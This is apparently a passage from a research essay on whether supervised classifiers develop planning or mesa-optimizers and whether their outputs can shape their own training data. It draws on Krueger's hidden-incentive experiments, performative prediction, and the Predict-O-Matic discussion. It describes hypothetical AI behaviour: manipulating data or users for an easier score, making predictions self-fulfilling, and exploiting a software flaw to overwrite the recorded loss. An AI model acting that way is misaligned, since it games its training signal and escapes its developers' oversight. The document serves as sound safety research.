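The explanation also does not imply that a network will plan whenever consequences affect the label. Look-ahead can help in those cases, but training may still find another solution. Leela finds many good moves by recognizing patterns, and the Qwen models can rhyme without preparing the line. A network only has to get the right answer often enough, and relying on experience with similar cases may take less computation than working out the consequences.

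The evidence also doesn't show that this feature is responsible, because the systems differed in several other ways. The chess networks learned from a search program's labels, the language models were trained on more than next-word prediction, and the Sokoban agent differed from both in its memory and its rewards. A better experiment would train two copies of Leela's network on the same boards. One would learn to name the best move, and the other would learn to answer a question about the current position, such as which side has more pawns. If only the first developed connections from future moves to present ones, the difference would have to come from the labels.

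If the explanation is right, the safety of image classification depends on the labels rather than on the use of images. The labels "glass" and "table" describe what a photograph contains. "About to fall" requires the network to predict what will happen to the glass, and "the driver will stop in time" requires a prediction about a person as well as a car. All of these could be labels in an ordinary supervised dataset, where the network gives one answer for each picture.

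## Whether a model's outputs affect what it sees next

A classifier that learns to predict whether a driver will stop in time cannot affect the drivers in its training pictures, because those journeys are already over. If a carmaker uses it to sound a warning, drivers may brake in response, and the cameras will then record fewer crashes. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses a similar collision alert to illustrate auto-induced distributional shift, its term for an algorithm changing the distribution of its own inputs. Such changes are normal and usually welcome in reinforcement learning, but textbook classification assumes that they never happen.

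### Two causal diagrams

In a sequential task, an action affects later states and rewards:

$$\text{state}_1 \rightarrow \text{action}_1 \rightarrow \text{state}_2 \rightarrow \text{reward}_2$$

A robot that turns into a corridor sees the corridor next, and its next reward depends on what is there. In classification on i.i.d. data, the arrows stop at the loss for the current picture:

$$\text{image}_1 \rightarrow \text{prediction}_1 \rightarrow \text{loss}_1 \leftarrow \text{label}_1$$

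The next image has a separate diagram of the same shape, and no arrow leads to it from the first prediction. During training, the prediction does affect how gradient descent changes the parameters, but this would give a model a reason to predict differently only if its goals extended past the update.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, show how to read incentives from diagrams like these. Each diagram has a decision, a utility that the decision-maker is supposed to maximize, and other variables connected by arrows of cause and effect. They define an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X as follows. Suppose a decision d could change X while everything else stayed as it would have been. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy, some such change would alter the expected utility:

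$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d} \mid \text{observations}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{observations}]$$

Here U is the utility and U_{X_d} is the utility when d acts only through X. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows this incentive if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the utility.

One example is a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. The posts change users' opinions, which affect what they click on, so the system may have an incentive to manipulate those opinions. This incentive disappears if the designers instead reward the clicks that a separate model predicts from users' original opinions.

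In an image classifier, the decision is the prediction and the utility is the negative of the loss. Neither the current image nor the next one is on a path from the prediction to the utility, so the classifier has no instrumental control incentive on either. A clearer current image would lower the loss, but the prediction comes after the image and cannot change it.

The theorem depends on the diagram being correct, and Everitt and colleagues note that their method cannot compare the strengths of different incentives. The theorem also covers only policies that are optimal for the stated utility. Gradient descent may produce a policy that isn't, such as a mesa-optimizer with a different objective, whose incentives would need a separate diagram. We also can't infer from a missing arrow to the next image whether the network compares several interpretations of the current one.

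### What gradient descent gives credit for

We can see the same difference in the gradients. Suppose a model with parameters θ gives an answer a₁ to the first input, and the second input x₂ depends on that answer. The full effect of a small parameter change on the total loss is

$$\frac{dL}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial L_1}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial L_2}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial L_2}{\partial x_2}\,\frac{\partial x_2}{\partial a_1}\,\frac{\partial a_1}{\partial \theta}.$$

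The first two terms measure how the change affects each answer when both inputs stay the same. The third measures how the change affects the second loss by altering the second input. With a fixed set of photographs, ∂x₂/∂a₁ is zero, so the third term is also zero and training gives no credit for influencing later examples.

If the data do respond to the model, the third term is real, but ordinary supervised training still leaves it out because it treats each input as given. In *Partial Agency*, Demski considers a network that could make the next question much easier by scoring slightly worse on the current one. The gradient on the first question would work against this manipulation, while the gradient on the second would strengthen whatever parts of the network gave the easy answer, whether or not they had helped to make it easy. Demski compares the parts that didn't help to parasites, because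 they benefit from the manipulation without being penalized for it. He expects them to outgrow the manipulative part, but says manipulation could survive if the same parts happened to both manipulate the first question and answer the second.

Reinforcement learning avoids this by tracking which earlier actions helped produce later rewards. Demski calls a learner that ignores such later benefits *myopic*.

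Rohin Shah suggested in the comments that the i.i.d. assumption explains the effect, since an algorithm that assumes independent examples cannot represent one answer influencing the next. Demski at first agreed, but then argued in *IID vs Myopia* that i.i.d. data and myopia are different. When data are i.i.d., a learner has nothing to gain from influencing later inputs, while a myopic learner doesn't pursue such gains even where they exist.

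| | Outputs do not affect later inputs | Outputs affect later inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Training credits only the immediate result | A classifier learning from a fixed set of photographs | A deployed classifier that developers keep retraining on new photographs |
| Training also credits later results | A reinforcement learner whose actions change nothing | A reinforcement learner finding its way through a maze |

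A classifier trained on a fixed set of photographs is protected both by myopia and by the fact that its outputs don't affect what it sees next. Once developers deploy it and retrain it on the resulting data, only myopia protects it.

Demski called his argument "very rough intuitions" and asked whether anyone could formalize it. He also warned that it is not a direct argument against inner optimizers, his term for what Hubinger and colleagues call mesa-optimizers. An inner optimizer might be a single coherent structure that receives all the credit, with few parasites able to exploit its strategy. It could also give myopic answers throughout training while having less myopic goals, or be fully myopic and still have goals very different from its designers'.

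### Learners that can avoid difficult tasks

A stronger claim, made on an online forum, is that supervised training on i.i.d. data only weakly favours mesa-optimizers, provided that the data don't require the model to predict other agents. Their only advantage is that they might do better than brittle heuristics on many simple tasks. By the same argument, training strongly favours them when the model can influence its own training path, because an algorithm can then protect itself by steering away from tasks it expects to fail. A supervised model can't do this because it doesn't control which tests it faces or when.

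The claim that a supervised model's outputs don't affect what it sees next is true when the dataset is fixed. It is less clear in active learning, where a classifier's outputs help decide which photographs people label next. But programmers usually write the selection rule, and a common one picks the photographs that the classifier is least sure about, rather than letting it avoid hard cases.

Reinforcement learners have some control over what they encounter. An agent that stays out of a difficult room will get little training on it. However, developers often reset the environment to starting points that the agent didn't choose, and the agent will lose reward by avoiding the room unless it can earn as much elsewhere. If the reward is inside, training will push the agent to go in.

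The weakest step in the argument is from steering what the model sees to optimization. Suppose an agent has learned always to turn left at a certain junction. It never sees the corridor on the right, so training never corrects any flaws in how it would behave there. This habit requires no search or objective. To avoid correction deliberately, the agent would have to represent its own training and prefer some outcomes of it to others, which is much more demanding.

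The argument therefore gives a reason to expect more varied behaviour, and perhaps more mesa-optimizers, to survive in reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show that the pressure toward mesa-optimizers is strong. Hubinger's guess that OpenAI Five consisted mostly of heuristics is slight evidence against strong pressure, since Dota gave those agents a great deal of control over what they encountered next. Researchers found plans in the Sokoban agent, which is evidence for planning in reinforcement learning, but the agent used the plans to solve levels rather than avoid them.

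### Hidden incentives and outer training loops

Krueger and colleagues tested whether supervised learners ignore opportunities to influence their data. They call an incentive *hidden* if a learner behaves as though it did not exist, and *revealed* if the learner would pursue it given enough capacity and training. In their tests, learners could improve their performance by making better predictions or by making the data easier to predict.

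The supervised test has no images or other inputs. At each step, the model predicts two random numbers, A and B. Both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for B, A will be exactly zero on the next step and therefore perfectly predictable.

Suppose each number normally has a variance of 1. A model that always predicts zero has an average total squared error of 2. A model that always predicts slightly more than 0.5 for B has an error of about 1.25 on B and none on A, so its total error is lower even though its prediction for B is worse.

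Ordinary gradient descent almost never found this trick. The prediction for B is a separate parameter, and its gradient depends only on the error for B, which pulls it toward zero. The trick reduces the error for A on the next step, so this benefit doesn't contribute to the gradient for B's parameter.

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training. It trains many copies of the model, each in its own copy of the environment. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20% of models with duplicates of the best 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. If one model happens to predict more than 0.5 for B, its numbers become easier to predict, its score improves, and the outer loop duplicates it. The loss function is unchanged, but the models now often exploit their influence on the data, particularly when the population is large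 and the intervals are short.

This happened even when the outer loop compared the models after every step, which seems to leave no time for an investment to improve later results. Krueger and colleagues think the outer loop was also exploiting a correlation. A model that predicts more than 0.5 for B now probably did so on the previous step too, so it already has the benefit of that earlier prediction when the outer loop compares it with the others.

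This explanation was supported by a second test, a game in which cooperating loses the player half a point immediately but gains a whole point on the next step. The test used Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that estimates the value of each action, set to consider only the immediate reward. It should have learned never to cooperate, but with certain starting conditions, 10 out of 30 learners cooperated most of the time, even without an outer loop. These learners usually repeated their last action, so they tended to cooperate just after having cooperated, when rewards were higher. This made cooperating look better than it was. An algorithm may therefore not be myopic even if its designers intend it to be.

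Context swapping, the researchers' proposed remedy, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. If a learner makes its environment easier, the next learner there gets the benefit. This deliberately creates the parasites in Demski's argument. In most versions of both tests, context swapping reduced the undesirable behaviour to close to the level without an outer loop. In one exception, a version of the game with only 10 learners and comparisons after every step, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

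A more realistic experiment simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender was a small classifier that predicted which article a user would click on. Showing an article increased users' interest in its topic, and users who liked the top article became more likely to return. With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner and changed the users more. After a few hundred steps, the site usually had only one type of user. This extra change occurred only with recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, and context swapping didn't reduce it.

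Krueger and colleagues designed these environments so that a learner could influence its later inputs, so the experiments don't measure how often such influence matters in practice. They do show that a supervised learner can begin to produce outputs because of their effect on later inputs, without any change to its loss function. A company might cause this in an image classifier by training 20 versions, running them on different groups of customers, and keeping those with the highest accuracy on the photographs those customers then submitted.

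A model whose outputs influence its later inputs can behave in ways that look manipulative without being a mesa-optimizer. The model in the supervised test has only two adjustable numbers, which leaves no room for an internal search. The outer loop finds the strategy, and the model carries it out.

### Classifiers that change the pictures they are retrained on

A prediction is *performative* if it influences what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general framework for such predictions. It replaces the single fixed data distribution with a distribution map D(θ), which gives the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ.

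The simplest response is to retrain on the new data, but deploying the retrained model changes the data again. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes this as a repeated cycle of optimizing a model and then seeing the distribution shift. If retraining eventually returns the same model, that model is *performatively stable*. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) contrasts this with a *performatively optimal* model, which has the lowest loss on the data that its own deployment produces. With ℓ for the loss on an example z, the two definitions are

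$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_\theta \, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}[\ell(z;\theta)], \qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_\theta \, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

We compare image classifiers on fixed data, whereas in sequential decision-making the data change with each model, so a model can outperform others by producing easier data.

Imagine a resale website whose classifier estimates the probability that a photographed handbag is fake. For one popular design, all the photographs look alike, so the classifier gives each the same probability p, which the site shows to buyers. A higher p drives away sellers of fakes, and the share of fakes among next month's photographs is 0.3 − 0.5p.

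At first there are no warnings, and 30% of the bags are fake. The site trains the classifier to output 30%, and the share falls to 15%. After retraining, the classifier outputs 15%, and the share rises to 22.5%. The swings become smaller each month until both figures settle at 20%. The classifier is now stable and its prediction is accurate, with an average squared error of 0.16.

It could get a better score by exaggerating. If it reported 27.5%, only 16.25% of the bags would be fake. The prediction would be wrong, but the error would fall to about 0.149, because a collection with fewer fakes is easier to predict. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that this can happen with any strictly proper scoring rule, meaning one that gives honest probabilities the best expected score when predictions don't affect the outcome. Under fairly general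 assumptions, the best-scoring prediction almost never matches the probability that results from it.

Retraining the handbag classifier leads to the honest 20%, because each round takes the latest photographs as given. Choosing among versions by their live scores would favour the exaggeration, for the same reason that the outer loop did in Krueger's experiments. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) supports the claim about retraining with a general result. If an algorithm learns from a stream of examples, and its average disadvantage against the best fixed model on those examples shrinks to zero, then it converges to stability however the data respond to it. This result agrees with Demski's intuition that ordinary learning does not systematically search for profitable influence, though it concerns only where learning eventually settles, not every step on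 the way.

A stable classifier can still have a large effect on its inputs. People who sell fakes may crop out a badly stitched seam or copy the lighting of genuine listings, and the classifier will then learn from pictures it helped create. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) extends the framework to populations whose response also depends on their current state. For example, large sellers might replace their photographs within a day of an update, while small ones take months. The classifier deployed in January would then still affect the pictures in June. This has the same form as a sequential task, with each deployment as an action, although the developers who choose the next version may be the only ones planning.

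### The Predict-O-Matic

Demski used a fictional story to explore where such feedback might lead. The story is about the Predict-O-Matic, a powerful prediction system trained by something like gradient descent. One worry is that its predictions might be self-fulfilling. For example, if a trusted system predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure.

In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic*, John_Maxwell (2019) argued that the system would not do this by default. Its model of the world might include something called the Predict-O-Matic, but it would have no special reason to identify it with itself. It also couldn't base a prediction on that same prediction, because it wouldn't have finished computing it.

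Hubinger disagreed, arguing that if the training data contained enough information about the system, the system would have to model how it makes predictions. Storing that information both as its prediction method and as a fact about the world would be wasteful, so a preference for simple models would favour combining the two. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, thought that if a model's predictions affected its training data, gradient descent would eventually find models that made their own predictions come true. He thought the system probably wouldn't behave this way if developers trained it only on data it couldn't affect and then froze it.

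The disagreement about self-knowledge matters little for an ordinary image classifier, because photographs of dogs and trucks contain nothing about the model or its training algorithm. John_Maxwell pointed out that this is usually true of training data, and Hubinger answered that there would then be no reason for a model to represent itself.

Demski described another route to self-fulfilling predictions that requires neither self-knowledge nor planning. If someone often asks the Predict-O-Matic what they will do and tends to follow its answer, their behaviour becomes a little more regular. The system learns the pattern, and its next predictions make their behaviour more regular still, without the person intending it. A bird-identification app trained on its users' uploads could drift similarly if they stopped uploading species it failed to recognize, because its training pictures would gradually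 narrow to the species it already recognized.

Myopia does not rule out self-fulfilling prophecies either. In *IID vs Myopia*, Demski notes that a fully myopic predictor does not sacrifice accuracy now for accuracy later, but may still choose a prediction because making it will cause it to come true. This is consistent with myopia because it improves the score on the current question. An image classifier usually has little scope for this, since calling an animal a cat cannot turn it into one. But if annotators see the classifier's prediction before they decide on a label, and accept it when they are unsure, the prediction can make the recorded label agree with it.

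### Altering the label or the recorded loss

In a comment on *Partial Agency*, Wei Dai raised the more extreme possibility that training might produce a mesa-optimizer whose objective is to minimize the number in the computer's memory that records its loss. Giving good answers would usually be the best way to do this, so it would perform well on a wide range of questions. But if it understood the computer well enough, it might output a string that exploits a software flaw to overwrite the loss or the correct label.

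This can happen even if the model doesn't optimize for later examples, so showing that supervised learning is myopic would not rule it out. In terms of Everitt's diagrams, Dai adds a path from the prediction through the computer's memory to the recorded loss. The usual diagram omits that path because its author assumes the software works.

One commenter accepted that this was possible but said it would be very surprising. The commenter thought mesa-optimizers would probably have objectives that were simple and easy to state in terms of their inputs, much as evolution gave animals simple aims such as avoiding pain. An objective about a particular place in memory would need a complicated model of the computer. Dai answered that with diverse enough data and continued training, simpler objectives might perform worse than one about the recorded loss.

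A third commenter suggested that the objective could change after training. A system that kept learning about the world might start with the goal of answering accurately, notice that accuracy always matched a value in memory, and gradually come to pursue that value instead.

All these scenarios require several unlikely things to be true of an image classifier at once. The system would have to learn a great deal about the world, including its own hardware. A general question-answering system might do that, but training on labelled photographs does little to make a classifier learn how its computer stores numbers. A classifier also outputs only a short list of probabilities, which gives it far fewer ways to affect the world than an arbitrary string of text would.

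In the discussion of *IID vs Myopia*, Hubinger made a distinction much like the one between selecting an output by its score and selecting it by its effects. He thought a system might be safe if it simply tried to make the best prediction and didn't consider what its output would do. That would include a classifier that only compares labels with a picture, even if its answers have large effects.

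### Classifiers that choose where to look

Designers can make classification sequential even when each photograph is independent of the last. In 2014, Mnih and colleagues described a network that viewed an image through a series of small glimpses, choosing where to look next after each one, and then classified the object. They used reinforcement learning to train its choice of locations, with a reward for a correct final label. Some recent general-purpose models can also crop and enlarge part of a picture before answering a question about it.

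The causal diagram for a single picture then looks like the one for a sequential task:

$$\text{glimpse}_1 \rightarrow \text{location}_2 \rightarrow \text{glimpse}_2 \rightarrow \text{label} \rightarrow \text{reward}$$

Look-ahead could be useful to a network that chooses where to look next. Suppose it has narrowed an animal down to "wolf" or "husky". It would answer correctly 60% of the time if it looked at the ears, and 90% of the time if it checked the neck for a collar. A network that estimated both figures and chose the better option would be running a small internal search. A learned habit of checking the necks of doglike animals would work just as well in this case, so the sequential design makes search more useful but not necessary.

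Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that choices like these generally improve performance. He uses "tool AI" for a system that only provides information, such as an ordinary ImageNet classifier, and "agent AI" for one that takes actions. An agent can choose to only give an answer, so in principle it can do anything a tool can, and it can do better when other actions help.

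Branwen counts a network's choices about its own computation as actions. A network can focus on the most informative part of an input, choose how long to compute, or select which examples to learn from. He compares this to medical trials that stop early once the results are clear, which can need far fewer patients than trials of a fixed size. Because these choices improve both accuracy and efficiency, he expects developers who start with simple classifiers to face constant pressure to make them more like agents.

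The argument that an agent can always match a tool applies to the best possible agent. Branwen adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when actions are useless, and a long enough horizon to benefit from exploration. BagNets do well on ImageNet without choosing where to look, so making that choice may help little with ordinary photographs. It should help more when the important detail occupies a tiny part of a huge image, as in a satellite picture or a scan of a tissue sample.

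Systems called agents differ greatly in what they can affect. A network that can only move a viewing window across a photograph has an incentive to control what it sees next, since the next view affects whether it gets the label right. By the criterion of Everitt and colleagues, it has no incentive to control anything the window cannot affect, including the correct label, the next photograph and the people who will read its answer. A narrow set of actions therefore limits what a system can pursue, even if it searches those actions very thoroughly. It doesn't make the search less likely, though, so such a classifier could be more likely than a standard one to be a mesa-optimizer and still be almost as harmless.

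This protection depends on the actions staying narrow. A model that can crop a picture by running a program may be able to run other programs too. A system can also have wider effects when people act on its answers. Branwen's example is route-finding software, which only displays directions but changes traffic across a city because so many drivers follow them.

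## When the data contain many tasks or human behaviour

A standard image dataset gives every picture of a cat the same label, so a network can learn that label in training and store it in its parameters. Suppose instead each input consists of a few pictures with arbitrary labels, followed by one new picture to classify. Cats might be 0 and dogs 1 in the first input, and the reverse in the second. No fixed label for cats is correct for both inputs, so the network has to learn the labelling from the examples in each input as it runs.

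This is still classification. The network gives one answer per input, the answer has no effect on the next input, and the loss can be the usual cross-entropy. But training now rewards the network for containing a learning procedure. There are 3,628,800 ways to assign ten labels to ten classes, so memorizing every labelling would take far more capacity than a procedure that infers the labelling from the examples. Improving at a new task this way, without changing the parameters, is called in-context learning.

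### Which pictures teach a network to learn

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) studied which features of the training data lead to in-context learning. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Every training input had eight image-label pairs, followed by a ninth image for a 12-layer transformer to label.

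The labels in this experiment stayed the same throughout training, so the network could succeed either by memorizing each character's label or by looking for the same character among the eight examples. Two tests showed which it had done:

- To measure in-context learning, the researchers took two characters that the network had never seen, labelled them 0 and 1 at random, and gave four examples of each. Guessing between the two would be right half the time.
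- To measure memorization, they showed a familiar character that did not appear among the eight examples. Guessing would be right about once in 1,600 tries.

They first varied burstiness, the tendency of an item to appear several times close together, as a person's name does in a news story. In a bursty input, the character to be labelled appeared three times among the examples, and so did a second character, so that the network couldn't just give the most common label. As the number of bursty inputs in the training data increased, the network learned better from context and memorized less.

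In-context learning also improved as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, and again when rotating and flipping the images raised it to 12,800. It improved when each character had several possible labels, and when the drawings of a character varied more. Burstiness and a large number of characters were both necessary. The architecture was necessary too, since recurrent networks of the same size never did better than chance on the first test.

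Ordinary image datasets have few of these features. Developers usually shuffle the pictures and keep the labels fixed, and they often balance the classes. All three practices favour memorization. Even in the Omniglot experiments, some networks that began by learning from context moved toward memorization later in training. A standard classifier also receives one picture at a time, so its input contains no labelled examples to learn from.

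Most networks in the study could do only one of the two kinds of learning well. The exception was a network trained on data in which the xth most common character appeared in proportion to 1/x, so a few characters were very common and most were rare. With 12,800 characters, the ten most common make up about 29% of the data. The network memorized those and learned the others from context. Words in natural languages follow roughly the same pattern, which may help explain why language models do both.

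### From memorizing to learning

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, looked at how many tasks a network needs before it starts to learn in this way. They made each task from MNIST's handwritten digits by scrambling the images with a random matrix and shuffling the ten labels. Each task had its own fixed matrix and shuffle.

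A plain classifier that saw one scrambled image at a time could handle more tasks as it got larger, and the number grew in proportion to its size. It seems to have stored each task separately, and it failed on tasks that were not in its training data. A transformer that saw a series of labelled images from one task behaved differently, depending on the number of tasks:

1. With few tasks, it memorized them all, and seeing more examples from a task did not improve its answers.
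2. With more tasks, it used the examples to identify which familiar task it was facing. Its answers improved during the series, but only on tasks from training.
3. With at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough network, its answers also improved on new tasks, and even on pictures of clothing after training only on digits.

After training on the scrambled digits, the transformer saw 99 labelled images from a new task and then labelled a hundredth. Kirsch and colleagues compared it with an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, and with ordinary gradient descent, which updated a network's parameters after each example. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

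| Method | Digits | Clothing | Japanese characters | Small colour photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, parameters unchanged | 73.7% | 62.2% | 53.4% | 19.4% |
| LSTM, parameters unchanged | 25.4% | 28.1% | 18.1% | 12.1% |
| Ordinary gradient descent | 70.3% | 50.8% | 37.9% | 14.8% |

The transformer's learning procedure was therefore better than gradient descent at learning from very few examples, although neither learned much from photographs. Kirsch and colleagues also found that the amount the network can hold in memory while it runs limits such a procedure more than the number of parameters does.

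The 2019 toy model broadly predicts the jump at thousands of tasks, because shuffling labels increases N, the number of instances that need their own policy. All the pictures came from the same 70,000 digits, so memorizing became a bad strategy because of the variety of labellings and scramblings, not the subject matter. These results don't show what the learned procedure is or whether it searches for anything.

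### One step of gradient descent inside a transformer

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proposed a specific answer, which they worked out for linear regression. In that task, the input contains N examples, each pairing a list of numbers x_i with an answer y_i, and the aim is to find a matrix W that makes Wx_i close to y_i. The loss is

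$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert Wx_i - y_i\rVert^2,$$

and one step of gradient descent with step size η changes W by

$$\Delta W = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Wx_i - y_i)\,x_i^{\top}.$$

If W starts at zero, the prediction for a new input x after this step is

$$\hat{y} = \Delta W\,x = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i\cdot x).$$

Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), which follow the rule y = 2x, and the new input is 3. With a step size of 0.3, one step moves W from 0 to 1.5, so the prediction is 4.5. The last formula gives the same result directly: 0.15 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 4.5. A second step would move W to 1.875 and the prediction to about 5.6, closer to the correct answer of 6.

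An attention layer can also compute the last formula. It measures how well the new item matches each of the others, then adds up information from them in proportion to the match. In the construction, each item holds an example's x_i and y_i. One pair of learned matrices picks out the x parts, so the match is x_i · x. A third matrix picks out the y part, and a fourth multiplies the sum by η/N. The layer outputs the prediction that W would give after one step, without ever computing W explicitly, and further layers can take further steps.

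A transformer that can do this might not learn to do it in training, so von Oswald and colleagues trained single attention layers on regression tasks, with a new random rule for every task. To simplify the layers, they left out the softmax function that standard attention applies to the matches. After training, a layer's predictions almost exactly matched those of one gradient step. Its weights were also the same as the hand-built ones except in scale, and averaging the two sets did not change the loss. Networks with five layers did better than five steps of plain gradient descent and matched an improved version that also transforms the inputs at every step to make the problem easier.

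Nobody had asked these networks for gradient descent, but the researchers had trained them on nothing except sets of examples with answers. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, removed that condition. They trained transformers to predict the next item in a sequence, where each item was a fixed matrix times the one before, plus some noise, and every sequence had a different matrix. The early layers learned to join neighbouring items into pairs, which gave the later layers a set of examples to learn from. The later layers then reduced the loss

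$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}\frac{1}{2}\lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'}\rVert^2,$$

where s_t' is an item in the sequence and Φ is the network's current estimate of the matrix. A formula with 16 numbers could replace the 3,200 parameters in each attention head of a simplified six-layer network with almost no loss of accuracy. The trained transformers could also learn ordinary regression tasks from examples, although they had only ever predicted sequences.

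von Oswald and colleagues call L_t the mesa-objective and describe their networks as a toy model in which mesa-optimization occurs. They add that it needs more study outside such controlled settings. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) makes the limits more precise. It proves that a one-layer network trained on similar sequences will learn one step of gradient descent if the data meet a certain condition, but that in general it will not learn the plain version.

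### Whether a gradient step is a search

These networks are better candidates for mesa-optimizers than a residual network, whose blocks can't calculate the loss they tend to reduce. Their input includes labelled examples, so they can calculate how badly a rule fits the examples and improve the rule. If gradient descent counts as optimization when developers run it, it would be odd not to count it when a network runs it.

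With a single step, though, the description is partly a matter of taste. The formula for ŷ can be read as a gradient step, but also as a weighted sum of the examples' answers, in which similar examples count for more. A network that computes a weighted sum doesn't compare rules or check how well any of them fits.

In *Softmax ≥ Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) show that the same ambiguity arises in classification. Their task had five classes and 100 labelled points in each input, and they used standard softmax attention. They prove that one such layer can perform a step of gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, using a similarity measure that falls off with distance and a step size that adapts to the examples. Trained layers came very close to doing this. But Dragutinović and colleagues also describe the layers' behaviour more simply. Most layers attend to the examples nearest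 the new point and copy their labels, while a few attend to the farthest examples and rule out theirs.

Several successive steps are harder to explain as a vote, because each step starts from the errors left by the previous one. The deep networks of 2023 are therefore the clearest case of training producing an optimizer that nobody designed. Even in these networks, the objective is only to fit the examples in the input. It includes nothing about the world beyond those examples, and it starts over with each input.

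### Evidence from large language models

These experiments used small networks and artificial data. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi argued in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) that the results may not carry over to models that learn from ordinary text. They mainly tested LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and gave three kinds of evidence.

One argument is that LLaMA's weight matrices are not nearly sparse enough to match the regression construction, which requires more than 99.99% of the numbers in some matrices to be zero. This argument is weaker than it sounds because, as von Oswald and colleagues had pointed out, only certain products of the matrices have to match the construction. Two matrices full of non-zero numbers can have a product that is almost all zeros.

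The order of the examples is a bigger problem. A gradient step that averages over all the examples gives the same result in any order, but LLaMA's answers changed when researchers rearranged eight news stories labelled by topic. Its answers also changed more than those from versions of gradient descent that take the examples one by one. This rules out an exact match with ordinary gradient descent, but not a rougher version spread over many layers. LLaMA processes early examples without seeing later ones, so order could affect that version too.

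Shen and colleagues compared learning from context with training LLaMA on the same examples. Training on eight news stories gave 42% accuracy, and training on 512 gave 69%. Learning from context usually did better when there were few examples. LLaMA also tended to output different words under the two methods. The researchers suggest that LLaMA may use the examples to recognize a task it has already learned, much like Kirsch's transformers in their second phase. But they could not test every part of the model that might be doing the learning, so they call the equivalence of the two methods an open hypothesis.

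Whether large models learn from examples by implicit gradient descent is still an open question. *Learning without training* (2025) calls this a prominent hypothesis, and notes that research on standard transformers has largely used inputs made of question-and-answer pairs. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists it as one of several theories. A rival theory is that models average over the hypotheses that fit what they have read so far. Dragutinović and colleagues say the important remaining challenge is networks with several layers and standard components. The small experiments show that training can produce an optimizer when the data reward one, but nobody has shown that large models learn from examples this way.

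### The dispute over Botvinick's account

AI safety researchers had already argued about whether learning of this kind is mesa-optimization. Matt Botvinick, a neuroscientist at DeepMind, described how a second learning algorithm can emerge spontaneously in a network with short-term memory when it is trained by reinforcement learning on a series of related tasks. The experiments used bandit problems, in which an agent chooses between slot machines without knowing which pays best. The agent's parameters were fixed after training, but on every new problem it tried the machines and then settled on a good one.

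An online post about this in 2020 attracted a lot of attention, and some readers took it as evidence that mesa-optimization was more likely than they had thought. Rohin Shah objected that the result followed from basic theory. If an agent can't see which machine is best, the best policy must depend on what has happened so far, so any training method that finds a good policy will find one that seems to learn. Shah was willing to call this a learning algorithm, but he thought the result was almost no evidence that the network's weights encoded a search.

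An agent can adapt to each new pair of slot machines by staying with a machine after a win and switching after a loss. It only has to remember its last result, and it never compares the two machines. If one machine pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, in the long run the agent will spend 80% of its time on the better machine and win 68% of its games, compared with 50% if it chose at random.

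The post's author replied that researchers at OpenAI had described similar results in similar terms. Their agent learned to find its way out of new mazes quickly, and the author found it hard to imagine how it did this without something like a search. Hubinger agreed with Shah on the main point. He thought the results were not new and did not show how the models worked inside, although the 2019 paper had called this line of research the closest so far to producing mesa-optimizers.

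Shah and Hubinger were right about what the bandit results show, since learning without search doesn't meet the 2019 definition of mesa-optimization. The regression experiments are better evidence because the researchers compared the trained weights with a known algorithm.

Another participant thought that the ability to learn might matter for safety whatever the mechanism. A model can handle a new situation by recognising a familiar task or by learning something new. If people consider a model safe because it lacks some ability, but it can learn as it runs, it may acquire that ability later. This danger is small but real for an image classifier that learns from examples, because whoever supplies the examples decides what the labels mean.

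### Predicting people

Hubinger and colleagues gave a separate reason to expect mesa-optimizers when the data involve people. Humans often act as optimizers, so a model that predicts them well may have to reason about optimization, and it could then use the same ability to pursue its own objective.

A network might have to predict which way a woman will turn at a junction, given a street map and the fact that she wants to reach the station. It could do this accurately by finding the shortest route to the station and predicting the first turn. The part of the network that finds the route takes a destination and returns a plan. It would work equally well with any other destination, including one that had nothing to do with her.

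The argument has two gaps. First, a network can often predict people without doing any planning. It can learn that commuters turn left at 8 a.m. without representing where they are going. Second, a network that can work out the best plan for someone else doesn't necessarily choose its own outputs by planning. Training would have to reward using the planner that way, for example because the network's own task also involved reaching goals. An image classifier's task doesn't, so a route planner inside it would be used only for prediction.

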